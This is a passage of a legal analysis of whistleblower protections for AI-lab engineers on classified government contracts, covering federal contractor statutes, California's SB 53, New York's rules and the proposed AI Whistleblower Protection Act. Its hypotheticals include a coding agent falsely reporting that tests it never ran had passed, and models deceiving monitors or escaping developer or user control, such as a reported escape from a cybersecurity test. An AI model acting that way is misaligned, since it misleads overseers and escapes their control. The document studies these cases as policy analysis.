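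The standard of proof also favors the engineer, who needs to show only that the report contributed to the lab's decision. Proof that the manager knew about the report and acted soon afterward is enough. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Agencies do not have to meet this standard in disputes over security clearances.

An arbitration clause in the employment contract could still keep the case away from a jury. Both statutes bar employers from making staff waive their "rights and remedies", but in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) a federal appeals court held that this wording did not stop a company from sending a section 4712 claim to a private arbitrator. The court reasoned that an employee who arbitrates keeps the same rights and only argues for them in a different forum.

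### Are "other transaction" agreements contracts?

These protections depend on the lab being a "contractor", and it may not qualify as one. The Pentagon often buys new technology through other transaction agreements, which Congress exempted from most procurement law to attract companies that do not usually work for the government. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 award as a prototype other transaction agreement.

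Other transaction agreements take their name from 10 U.S.C. 4021, which allows the Pentagon to enter into "transactions (other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants)". Section 4701 protects employees of contractors and grantees, and defines a contract only as a contract awarded by the head of an agency. If an other transaction agreement is by definition not a contract or a grant, the lab's employees seem to fall outside the law. Congress's treatment of prototype agreements also supports this reading. In 10 U.S.C. 4022, it made them count as procurements under the rules on bribes and leaked bid information, but did not do the same for whistleblower protection.

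An engineer could reasonably argue that an other transaction agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense, because it is a binding exchange of promises for money. Section 4021 may use "contract" in the narrower sense of a standard procurement contract, but the definition in section 4701 does not mention procurement rules. Courts also tend to read anti-retaliation laws broadly, and it would be odd if Congress had meant an engineer's rights to depend on which type of agreement the Pentagon chose.

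The first reading is probably stronger because it rests on the words of two statutes, but the question appears unsettled. Section 3234 raises the same doubt for intelligence work, since it also refers to contractors and grantees.

After a successful prototype, the Pentagon may award a follow-on production contract, which could give an engineer clear protection that was missing during the prototype stage. A lab that supplies the same model as a subcontractor under a cloud company's ordinary contract would also be covered for that work. Few engineers see these agreements. The quickest solution would be for the Pentagon to write the protections of section 4701 into each one, though an engineer might have no right to sue under an agreement between the lab and the government. Protection under the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not depend on the type of agreement.

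### The intelligence exclusion

Under subsection (e), section 4701 does not apply to any element of the intelligence community. It also does not apply to a disclosure by an employee of an intelligence element's contractor if the disclosure relates to an activity of an intelligence element, or if the employee discovered the information while providing services to one. Section 4712(f) contains the same exceptions. Congress added the exceptions to the defense law in January 2013, in the same act that strengthened the rest of that law.

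The exclusion depends on the information disclosed as well as the contract. Suppose an engineer works on both an Army project and an NSA project and first sees a fault on the NSA's network. If the engineer then warns the Army that its version has the same fault, the warning may be unprotected, because the engineer discovered the fault during intelligence work. The engineer has a better argument if they can lawfully reproduce the fault on the Army system and report only that result. The exclusion can also reach an engineer who works only on the lab's commercial products but learns that the NSA is using one of them dangerously. If the lab has an NSA contract, the exclusion applies because the disclosure would be about an intelligence activity.

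Intelligence work may need a shorter list of recipients than section 4701's, which includes hundreds of legislators, every federal court and a large audit office. Only a few people may know about a compartmented program, and a law that protects reports to everyone on that list might encourage employees to take secrets to the wrong place, even if it does not authorize the disclosure. That risk is not a reason to stop an engineer who reports to the NSA's own inspector general, in a secure room, from suing a private employer that fires them for it. Congress could keep section 3234's recipients for intelligence work and add section 4701's remedies.

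### One warning on two contracts

Suppose a lab sells a coding agent to the government. An engineer at the lab finds that the agent reports new software as having passed tests that the agent never ran. The engineer's manager knows this, and the lab has billed the government for the tests. The engineer tells a cleared investigator in the Pentagon inspector general's office, using approved means. Two months later, the manager fires the engineer, whose clearance remains intact.

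The agent writes maintenance software for helicopters under an ordinary contract with an Army aviation command. The engineer has evidence of a violation of law related to the contract, and probably of a specific danger to safety as well. The inspector general is a listed recipient for the report. The engineer files a reprisal complaint, and the department can order the lab to take them back. If the department issues no order within 210 days and there is no extension, the engineer can sue. Because the manager knew about the report and acted soon after it, the lab has to produce strong evidence that it had another reason for its action. The state secrets privilege could still obstruct the case if the lab's defense depended on classified details of the helicopters, but most of the evidence would be invoices, emails and personnel records.

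If the contract is instead with the NSA, the agent writes software that sorts intercepted messages, and the engineer gives the same warning to the same investigator, both parts of the exclusion apply. The warning relates to an intelligence activity, and the engineer discovered the problem while working on an intelligence agency's contract. The engineer is then protected only by section 3234, which makes the firing illegal but gives them no right to sue.

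The NSA engineer may have other claims. Reporting that the lab falsely billed the government could support a retaliation suit under the False Claims Act. That claim would be much weaker if the lab had told the customer that the agent invented the results and had charged nothing. The Army engineer could still rely on the danger to helicopter crews.

### The Senate bill

On May 21, 2026, the Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, without objection. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) deletes the intelligence exclusion from both statutes.

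The bill would also help lab employees by protecting a person who refuses an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract. An engineer told to sign a false test certificate could refuse before any false report existed. Refusing an order that is merely unwise would not be protected. The bill also extends the ban on waivers to the "forum" for a claim and expressly includes arbitration agreements signed before a dispute, which would overturn the result in *Robertson*.

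Like section 3234, both laws currently excuse a company that acts on an official's mandatory order. The Senate bill would remove that excuse from both laws and state that no executive branch official has authority to request a reprisal. It would also let the agency head propose discipline for an official who requests one. The bill does not change section 3234, so a lab could still raise the excuse against a claim under that section.

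The bill does not change the rules on classified information. It moves section 4712's rule to a new subsection with the same wording and leaves section 827(h) as it is. It also does not mention other transaction agreements.

The definition of who is protected is harder to follow. The bill replaces "an employee" with "a protected individual". For defense work, this means a contractor or subcontractor of the Defense Department, an employee of one, or a person who performs personal services for the department under a contract. Each description comes with a list of examples, and the lists include state governments, tribal organizations and "an element of the intelligence community" within the department.

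State governments make sense as examples because they receive federal grants and employ people to spend the money, whereas an intelligence agency is normally the customer. As written, the example about employees covers "an employee of" an intelligence element, such as a civil servant at the NSA. No example covers an engineer at a lab that has the NSA as a customer.

The engineer would probably be covered under the bill anyway. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a company with an NSA contract is a contractor of the department, and the law's general wording would protect its employees. The exclusion now keeps them out, but the bill deletes it. The CIA is outside the Defense Department, but the amended section 4712 would protect employees of a lab that works for it because that section covers contractors of the "Federal Government".

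A lab's lawyers could argue that because Congress named the intelligence agencies' own employees but not their contractors' employees, it meant to leave the contractors' employees to section 3234. That argument is hard to reconcile with the deletion, since the old exclusion expressly covered disclosures by intelligence contractors' employees. An engineer might still spend a year litigating it. Congress could prevent this by adding a few words to cover employees of "a contractor of an element of the intelligence community".

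The definition also makes the company itself a protected individual. If a cloud company dropped a lab as a subcontractor because the lab had warned Congress about a dangerous use of its model, the lab might have a claim. The lab would find the law much harder to use if the Pentagon itself ended the lab's contract, because the remedies are orders and lawsuits against contractors.

This bill protects former employees only if they made their disclosure before they left. An engineer who resigns and then reports the problem could use the urgent-concern procedure, but the bill would not protect them if, for example, the lab later gave them a damaging reference.

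### The House bill and the postponed vote

The House passed its version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on July 20, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The two versions share much of their content, but accounts differ on whether the House bill keeps the exclusion for intelligence community contractors. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported that the House bill does not cover these contractors and that the chambers had to resolve their differences. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the legislation, wrote in *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) that both bills end the exclusion.

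FEDmanager is probably right, because it identified intelligence contractors as a specific difference between the bills, whereas the center described both bills in a single list. If so, the House bill would give the Army engineer the new protections for refusing unlawful orders and avoiding arbitration, but would not change the NSA engineer's protections.

The House took up the subject again on November 30, this time debating the Senate's bill. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) describes the debate. Representative Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, moved the bill and said the housing department's inspector general had found that gaps in protection discouraged contractors' employees from coming forward. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, supported it. The presiding member ruled that the bill had passed on a voice vote, but Grothman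 objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the decision. Members often make that objection to get a recorded vote, so it does not suggest that Grothman had turned against the bill.

House leaders scheduled the vote for the next day. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) lists the bill "as amended" but doesn't describe the amendment, so it is unclear whether the House version of S. 4631 keeps the Senate's language on intelligence contractors. The House may have replaced the Senate's text with its own from July, or it may have changed something unrelated.

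For a lab engineer, deleting the exclusion matters more than the definition of a protected individual. If the House amendment drops the confusing references to intelligence elements but still deletes the exclusion, the general words would probably cover employees of NSA contractors. Those employees would gain almost nothing if the amendment keeps the references and restores the exclusion. In either case, the Senate would have to accept the amendment before the bill could go to the president.

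## California's SB 53

State law also protects engineers who work in California, whatever Congress decides about federal contractors. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of it sets out what the largest AI developers must publish and report. Its whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, adds to an older statute, section 1102.5, which covers employees in every industry. The older statute is often more useful for an engineer on a classified project.

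### How SB 53 builds on section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. Employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. The section also protects testimony before a public body holding an inquiry.

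Section 1102.5 does not protect warnings about dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a lab whose tests show that its model, with a little jailbreaking, can very effectively help someone make a bioweapon. If the lab releases the model anyway and no law forbids it, the section does not protect an employee who warns the government.

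SB 53 protects some employees who give that kind of warning. It also made several safety practices legal duties, and any employee can report a breach of them under section 1102.5. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) bars a "frontier developer" from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

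### Which companies meet the threshold

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Few companies publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot easily tell which ones qualify as frontier developers. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large one. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue now counts toward the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

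Anthropic is probably covered, but its position is less clear. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. But a single model above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model may have crossed it. Anthropic also called itself a frontier AI developer in its letter supporting the bill, which the California Legislature (2025) quoted in a floor analysis. An employee would still want better evidence before relying on the law.

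A safety researcher at a covered company, which may include Anthropic, can report a catastrophic risk from a smaller model even though the company may not have to publish a report on that model. The duties to publish reports and follow a framework apply only to "frontier models", those above the compute threshold. The whistleblower chapter uses the broader term "foundation model", which has no compute threshold.

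The compute threshold may soon change. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, listed the choice of companies among the decisions California still had to make. The proposed federal whistleblower bill has a lower threshold.

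### Covered employees

Only a "covered employee" can use SB 53's protection for reports of danger. The term means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
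- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

It is unclear how far down the organization this responsibility extends. The Institute for Law & AI noted that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since the list includes stolen weights, while a narrow one might cover only specialists in catastrophic risk. Among the cleared staff OpenAI has promised the Pentagon, the safety researchers fit the definition better than the engineers who help officers use the model. An engineer could strengthen their case for being covered by asking to have safety duties included in their written job description.

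The definition excludes independent contractors, though labs often hire them to probe models for weaknesses. The Institute points out that California's Labor Code governs only employment under California law, so an engineer whom a San Francisco lab stations permanently at the NSA in Maryland may also have no claim.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the developer has violated SB 53's rules or that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

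A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
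- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The words about human oversight exclude much military and intelligence work. If NSA staff direct a model through a cyberattack, the attack does not fit the second category, however much damage it does. The third category is more promising for a lab engineer because it also covers a model that escapes its user's control. When a lab supplies a model to the NSA, the agency is the user, so a model that escapes the agency's control can qualify even if the lab never lost control of its own copy.

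### Reporting channels and remedies

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a superior at the company, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The last category might exclude a company lawyer with no safety duties. Section 1102.5 doesn't require the recipient to be a covered employee, so it can protect a report of lawbreaking to that lawyer. Neither statute expressly protects a disclosure to the press.

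Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but must have "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation case. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

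An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can issue a temporary order if it has reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue one, the court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from reporting. Such an order could return an engineer to work within weeks, whereas a federal complaint about a lost clearance can take years.

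Lawyers disagree about whether employees can recover damages under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advised employers that covered employees may recover them, while Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) described relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. SB 53 mentions only injunctions and fees, but these are in addition to any remedies under other state laws. An employee who reports a violation can also sue under section 1102.5, so the disagreement mainly affects people who report a danger that breaks no law. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) noted that California's judge-made law against firings that offend public policy might help them too. She also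 noted that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so some of these cases may never reach a jury.

### "Lawful activity of the federal government"

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion could cover only the government's own actions, or also a company's classified work for the government.

A lab's lawyers would favor the broader reading. They could argue that a lab carries out the government's activity when an agency hires it to build a model to the agency's specifications. Federal courts already let contractors share the government's immunity from some lawsuits when they follow its valid instructions. The lawyers could add that the definition starts with the developer's conduct, so it would never have covered an action the government takes alone. On this view, legislators must have meant work that companies and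 agencies do together.

The text better supports the narrower reading. SB 53 refers elsewhere to "the frontier developer's activities", so the drafters could have used that phrase in the exclusion but did not. A separate provision on federal contracts displaces the act only where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract's terms. That provision would matter much less if the exclusion already covered everything a lab does under contract. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally. The exclusion still has a purpose under the narrower reading, because it removes cases in which a lab's model contributes to harm resulting from the government's own decision to use the model.

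An engineer should therefore ask whether the risk comes from the company's activity or the government's. Suppose a lab keeps the weights of a government model on its own poorly secured servers, and a thief could use them to make a biological weapon. That risk comes from how the company stores the model, and a federal contract should not change that. But if an agency lawfully uses the model to sabotage an enemy's power grid, SB 53 does not protect a warning about the danger, because it comes from the government's activity.

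A model that escapes from an agency's network falls between these cases. The lab could argue that the risk arose from the agency's lawful decision to run the model. The engineer could answer that a model outside the agency's control is not carrying out the agency's activity. The engineer has the better argument because the definition expressly includes evading a user's control, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

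The exclusion applies only to "lawful" programs, but the legal opinion that would settle whether a program is lawful may be in a compartment the engineer cannot access. If the dispute reached court, a state judge might have to decide whether a secret federal program was legal, unless the state secrets privilege ended the case first.

### False statements and broken frameworks

The exclusion has less effect on reports that the company violated SB 53. Suppose a large lab promises in its framework to run sabotage tests before delivering any frontier model to any customer. It then skips the tests on the version it builds for the NSA and assures the agency that it followed the framework.

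The lab has probably broken the law twice, by failing to comply with its framework and by making a materially false statement about its compliance. The ban on false statements covers private ones too, so a letter to a customer can violate it. It excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Because the report concerns a violation, any employee can make it under section 1102.5, and the engineer doesn't need to estimate how many people the untested model might kill. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is also a federal crime, so the report would have a basis under section 1102.5 even without SB 53.

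A vaguer false statement might not violate SB 53. If the lab told the public only that its government work posed no catastrophic risk, it could argue that the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from lawful federal activity. A lab can also write its framework to leave out classified deployments, so that it makes no promises about them. An engineer would need to compare the framework's wording with what happened, and that comparison may itself be classified.

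Incidents on secret networks raise a similar problem. The deception category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's own controls. A model that deceives only the NSA's monitoring software isn't covered, though one that deceives safety systems the lab runs for the agency might be. But the lab still could not lawfully send classified details to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The engineer would have a stronger case if the lab could have filed an unclassified report and chose not to.

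### Who may lawfully receive the secret

SB 53 does not define "federal authority", but an inspector general should qualify because the office is part of the federal government and has legal power to investigate. Only Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* suggests a narrower meaning. It paraphrases the term as "federal regulators", but a law firm's summary carries little weight against the statute's broader wording.

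The Institute for Law & AI and Luskin both doubted that the term "authority" clearly includes members of Congress. A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony, which is authority in the ordinary sense. But SB 53 uses "authority" elsewhere for bodies such as law enforcement and public safety agencies, and legislators who want to protect reports to members of Congress usually mention them explicitly. Section 1102.5 may protect reports to a committee that has opened an inquiry, since such a committee looks like a "public body", but it covers only violations of law. An engineer who reports to an inspector general first avoids the question, and may still reach the intelligence committees through the urgent-concern procedure.

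Luskin also asked whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because SB 53 lets employees use the state attorney general's whistleblower hotline and requires the attorney general to report to the state legislature each year. The US attorney general would in any case be covered as a federal authority.

California's attorney general is a good recipient for an unclassified report. The office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, and the caller's identity stays confidential during the initial review (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. But the attorney general may share these reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies after considering risks to national security, so a classified detail in one could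 reach several offices that aren't authorized to have it.

Some state officials hold federal clearances, mostly for work on terrorism, but they would rarely have a need to know about an NSA test result. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit certain company reports to staff with a "specific need to know", but this rule is separate from the federal determination of who needs to know classified information.

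The anonymous company channel is no safer for secrets. Reports go to officers and directors, many of whom may have no clearance, and may travel over an ordinary company network. Anonymity also makes it hard for a cleared investigator to confirm that the sender and the information belong to the same program. If only six employees work on a classified project, a detailed complaint about it is barely anonymous. A lab could set up a separate channel on an approved system, with recipients cleared for each program, but SB 53 does not require one. Without such a channel, the engineer should keep the report unclassified and omit the customer's name if it is secret.

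### What state law can do about federal secrets

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so California can't authorize its attorney general to receive classified federal information. SB 53 contains no such authorization. It restricts what a company may do to an employee but gives the employee no immunity from federal prosecution.

SB 53 can protect a report to an authorized federal recipient. If an engineer takes classified test results to a cleared NSA investigator by approved means, federal law permits the disclosure, and SB 53 forbids the private employer to fire the engineer for it. The lab can comply with both laws by protecting the classified information and not retaliating against the engineer.

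The Supreme Court allowed a similar combination of federal and state remedies in *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained to managers and federal regulators about radioactive contamination and lost her job. Congress had already created a federal procedure for nuclear whistleblowers, and General Electric argued that it barred her state lawsuit. The justices unanimously disagreed because they found no clear sign that Congress wanted to exclude state remedies, even though the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety.

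That reasoning should help an engineer on an NSA contract. Section 3234 forbids the lab to retaliate but gives the engineer no right to sue, while section 1102.5 can provide that right if the report concerned a violation of law. The intelligence exclusion in the federal contractor statutes limits only those statutes. The lab could answer that Congress deliberately kept intelligence disputes out of court and that a state lawsuit would defeat that purpose. *English* makes this argument harder to win, but intelligence contracts involve secrecy concerns that were absent in that case. A court would also still refuse to review a clearance decision.

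Two other limits could defeat the claim. First, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the contract lets the NSA order an engineer off the project, the lab can obey without violating SB 53, but the order wouldn't justify firing the engineer. This exception applies only to SB 53, so it does not weaken a claim under section 1102.5. Second, on some military bases, state laws passed after the federal government took control do not apply unless Congress allows them. In *Taylor v. Lockheed Martin* (2000), a California appeals court used this doctrine to reject state whistleblower claims by a worker at Vandenberg Air Force Base. An engineer who works inside a secure government site should find out who has legal jurisdiction over the land.

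The Trump administration also wants to eliminate state AI laws. The San Francisco Public Press reported that a December 2025 executive order directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn them. The order alone cannot overturn SB 53, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Section 1102.5 is a much less likely target because it is a general employment law.

### Objections and defenses

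SB 53 began as a broader whistleblower bill. The March 2025 draft covered all employees of the largest developers, although it set the threshold for deaths at 100 rather than 50. The September 2 version also covered contractors. Three days later, amendments removed contractors and added the exclusion for lawful federal activity, among many other changes. The Legislature's analysis listed the changes without explaining them. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, for the reasons, he said he could not recall the details.

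Critics think the final version requires employees to know too much. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict the required damage. The Institute for Law & AI observed that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents would be enough. It also doubted that the Labor Code's $10,000 maximum penalty for retaliation would deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

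The Public Press went further and misread the law when it wrote that most reports qualify only after someone has suffered harm. The list of critical safety incidents, which mostly involve actual harm, defines which employees are covered. Those employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk even if it has not yet caused harm. Rosenberg's objection is stronger, though the employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, not proof.

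Luskin criticized the federal exclusion. She wrote that the government's atomic tests in Nevada were lawful, yet they killed people and damaged the health of many others. Her example shows that lawful activities can still be unsafe. The Public Press argued that the exclusion would also leave employees unprotected if a federal agency accidentally killed people with an out-of-control AI system. That claim is too broad if the danger came from the lab's own defective work, or if the model had escaped the agency's control.

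Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the paper that protecting too many people would make it easier to misuse the law against companies, which also worried about losing trade secrets. Business groups went further and argued that existing law was enough. In a joint letter, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that employees needed a bright-line rule, and that terms such as "substantial danger" were too subjective for research in which experts disagree about risk. Wiener replied to critics that the law was new in protecting reports of dangerous practices that may be legal. This protection was new for AI, but aviation and railroad laws already offered something similar.

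Nobody has given an official reason for the federal exclusion. The most likely reason is that a state has no power to supervise federal operations, and a law that appeared to try would have invited a lawsuit. That would justify stopping California from regulating the NSA. It is a weaker reason to let a private lab fire someone for warning an inspector general, because California would be restraining only the lab. The drafters could have applied the exclusion to the company's safety duties but not to the whistleblower chapter.

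### New York's rules

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 in its thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against California's usual 15 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). For whistleblower protection, New York relies on its existing employment law, which covers reports of what an employee reasonably believes is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." The employee need not work in safety or predict more than 50 casualties, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. The law also has no AI-specific exclusion for lawful federal activity, so a New York engineer worried about a government model may have a better claim than a Californian.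 *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report such practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints. Federal secrecy law still applies, so engineers may not submit classified material through the portal.

### The record so far

As of early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no retaliation lawsuit or state penalty under its whistleblower chapter appears to have become public. Employees may have had little to report, companies may have settled disputes quietly, or few people may have trusted the law enough to use it.

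Annual reports required from January 1, 2027, should provide the first official figures. The attorney general must report anonymized, combined information about covered employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise national security, so the figures may include little about classified projects. They may also omit employees who reported a violation under section 1102.5 without using SB 53's own chapter.

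California legislators are also considering the Assure Act, which would bring outside auditors into major AI developers and extend the state's AI rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). An auditor could give uncleared employees another person to approach about a commercial model, but would need federal access before hearing about a classified one.

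## The proposed federal AI whistleblower law

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would set one rule for AI workers throughout the country, whose rights under state law depend on where they work. It would also let some engineers on NSA contracts sue the lab before a jury, which section 3234 does not allow. But the bill does not mention classified information, so its value to those engineers depends mostly on how courts would interpret the phrase "lawful act".

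### What an employee could report

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". As under section 3234, they need only a reasonable belief that they are reporting one.

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" means at or above the state of the art at the time. An engineer could therefore report that the lab keeps the weights of its newest NSA model on a poorly protected server, even if nobody has stolen them. The same lapse might not count if the model were two years old, even if the agency still relied on it.

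An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a substantial and specific danger to national security or to public health or safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) shows why this matters with the case of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The paper argues that current law does not make clear whether an employee who had warned the government beforehand would have been protected from reprisal.

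For classified work, this definition has three advantages over existing laws. Unlike SB 53, it has no minimum number of deaths and no exclusion for lawful federal activity. It also covers dangers to national security, which sections 3234 and 4701 don't list, so a model that quietly corrupts intelligence reports could qualify even if it threatens nobody's health. Finally, the bill doesn't specify who must have failed to respond, so the NSA's failure could count as well as the lab's.

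The bill's weak point is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by two nonprofits that support the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose deleting it. They object that no other federal whistleblower law contains the phrase, and that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defense.

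Secrecy makes the problem worse, because an agency may have fixed the fault inside a compartment the engineer can't access. If the engineer is the first person to notice a danger, the lab could also use the phrase to argue that there was no failure to report, because nobody had yet had a chance to respond.

### Who may report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees of any rank, along with current and former independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

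Under the bill, an "employer" is whoever pays the person for the work. Gitau and colleagues point out that this leaves out researchers at independent testing organizations, who often examine a lab's model under an unpaid partnership. Similarly, if a lab is a subcontractor and the cloud company that holds the main contract demands an engineer's removal, the engineer may have no claim against the cloud company, because the lab pays their salary.

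The employee may report to:

- the "appropriate regulatory official" or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor at the employer
- a colleague whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem

This list omits inspectors general, even though they are usually the safest recipients of a classified complaint. An engineer could argue that the Pentagon inspector general's office is a law enforcement agency because it has a criminal investigative branch, but the argument is weaker for an inspector general who mostly audits programs and recommends changes. It is also hard to identify the "appropriate regulatory official" for a dangerous model because the federal government has no general AI regulator.

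### From complaint to court

An employee who suffers reprisal would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill uses the procedure and standard of proof from a 2000 law on airline whistleblowers, and that standard favors the employee in the same way as section 4701's.

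The bill allows at least six years from the reprisal to file a lawsuit in some cases, and never more than ten. But an employee must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline law allows only 90 days for that complaint. The bill probably adopts that deadline along with the rest of the airline law's procedure, so a fired engineer who waits longer could lose the right to sue.

The borrowed procedure also poses a danger for people who work with classified information. The airline law requires the Labor Department to send the accused party the allegations and the substance of the evidence, and the bill extends that notice to everyone named in the complaint. Any classified details in the complaint would reach officials and company lawyers who may lack clearances. The engineer should write only that they reported a safety problem to a certain office on a certain date and lost their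 job two weeks later.

An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The amount of back pay could depend on whether courts count equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. At that salary, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $557,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Reinstatement has limits in classified work, because a court can't make the lab restore a clearance that the government has withdrawn.

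No contract could waive these rights. The bill expressly applies this rule to agreements that require arbitration first, so it avoids the problem that made the employee lose in *Robertson*.

### Two readings of "lawful act"

The bill forbids reprisal for "any lawful act" of giving information to someone on the list. Suppose the engineer takes classified test results to a senator who has no role in overseeing the program, and the lab fires them.

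The lab would argue that the word "lawful" leaves every secrecy rule in place, so the bill protects a disclosure only if other laws already permit it. Section 793 makes it a crime to give secrets to an unauthorized person.

The engineer would reply that Congress made the disclosure lawful by naming the recipient. The Espionage Act never defines who is "entitled to receive" defense information, and a later statute that protects reports to any member of Congress could fill that gap. The bill also covers dangers to national security. Much of the best evidence of such dangers is classified, so the engineer would argue that Congress must have expected some of it to reach the recipients the bill names.

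The lab's argument is much stronger. If the list authorized disclosure, an engineer could give classified information to any member of Congress, any law enforcement agency (perhaps even a county sheriff's office), or an uncleared colleague who seemed able to help. The word "lawful" would also be almost redundant, since every disclosure to a listed recipient would be lawful.

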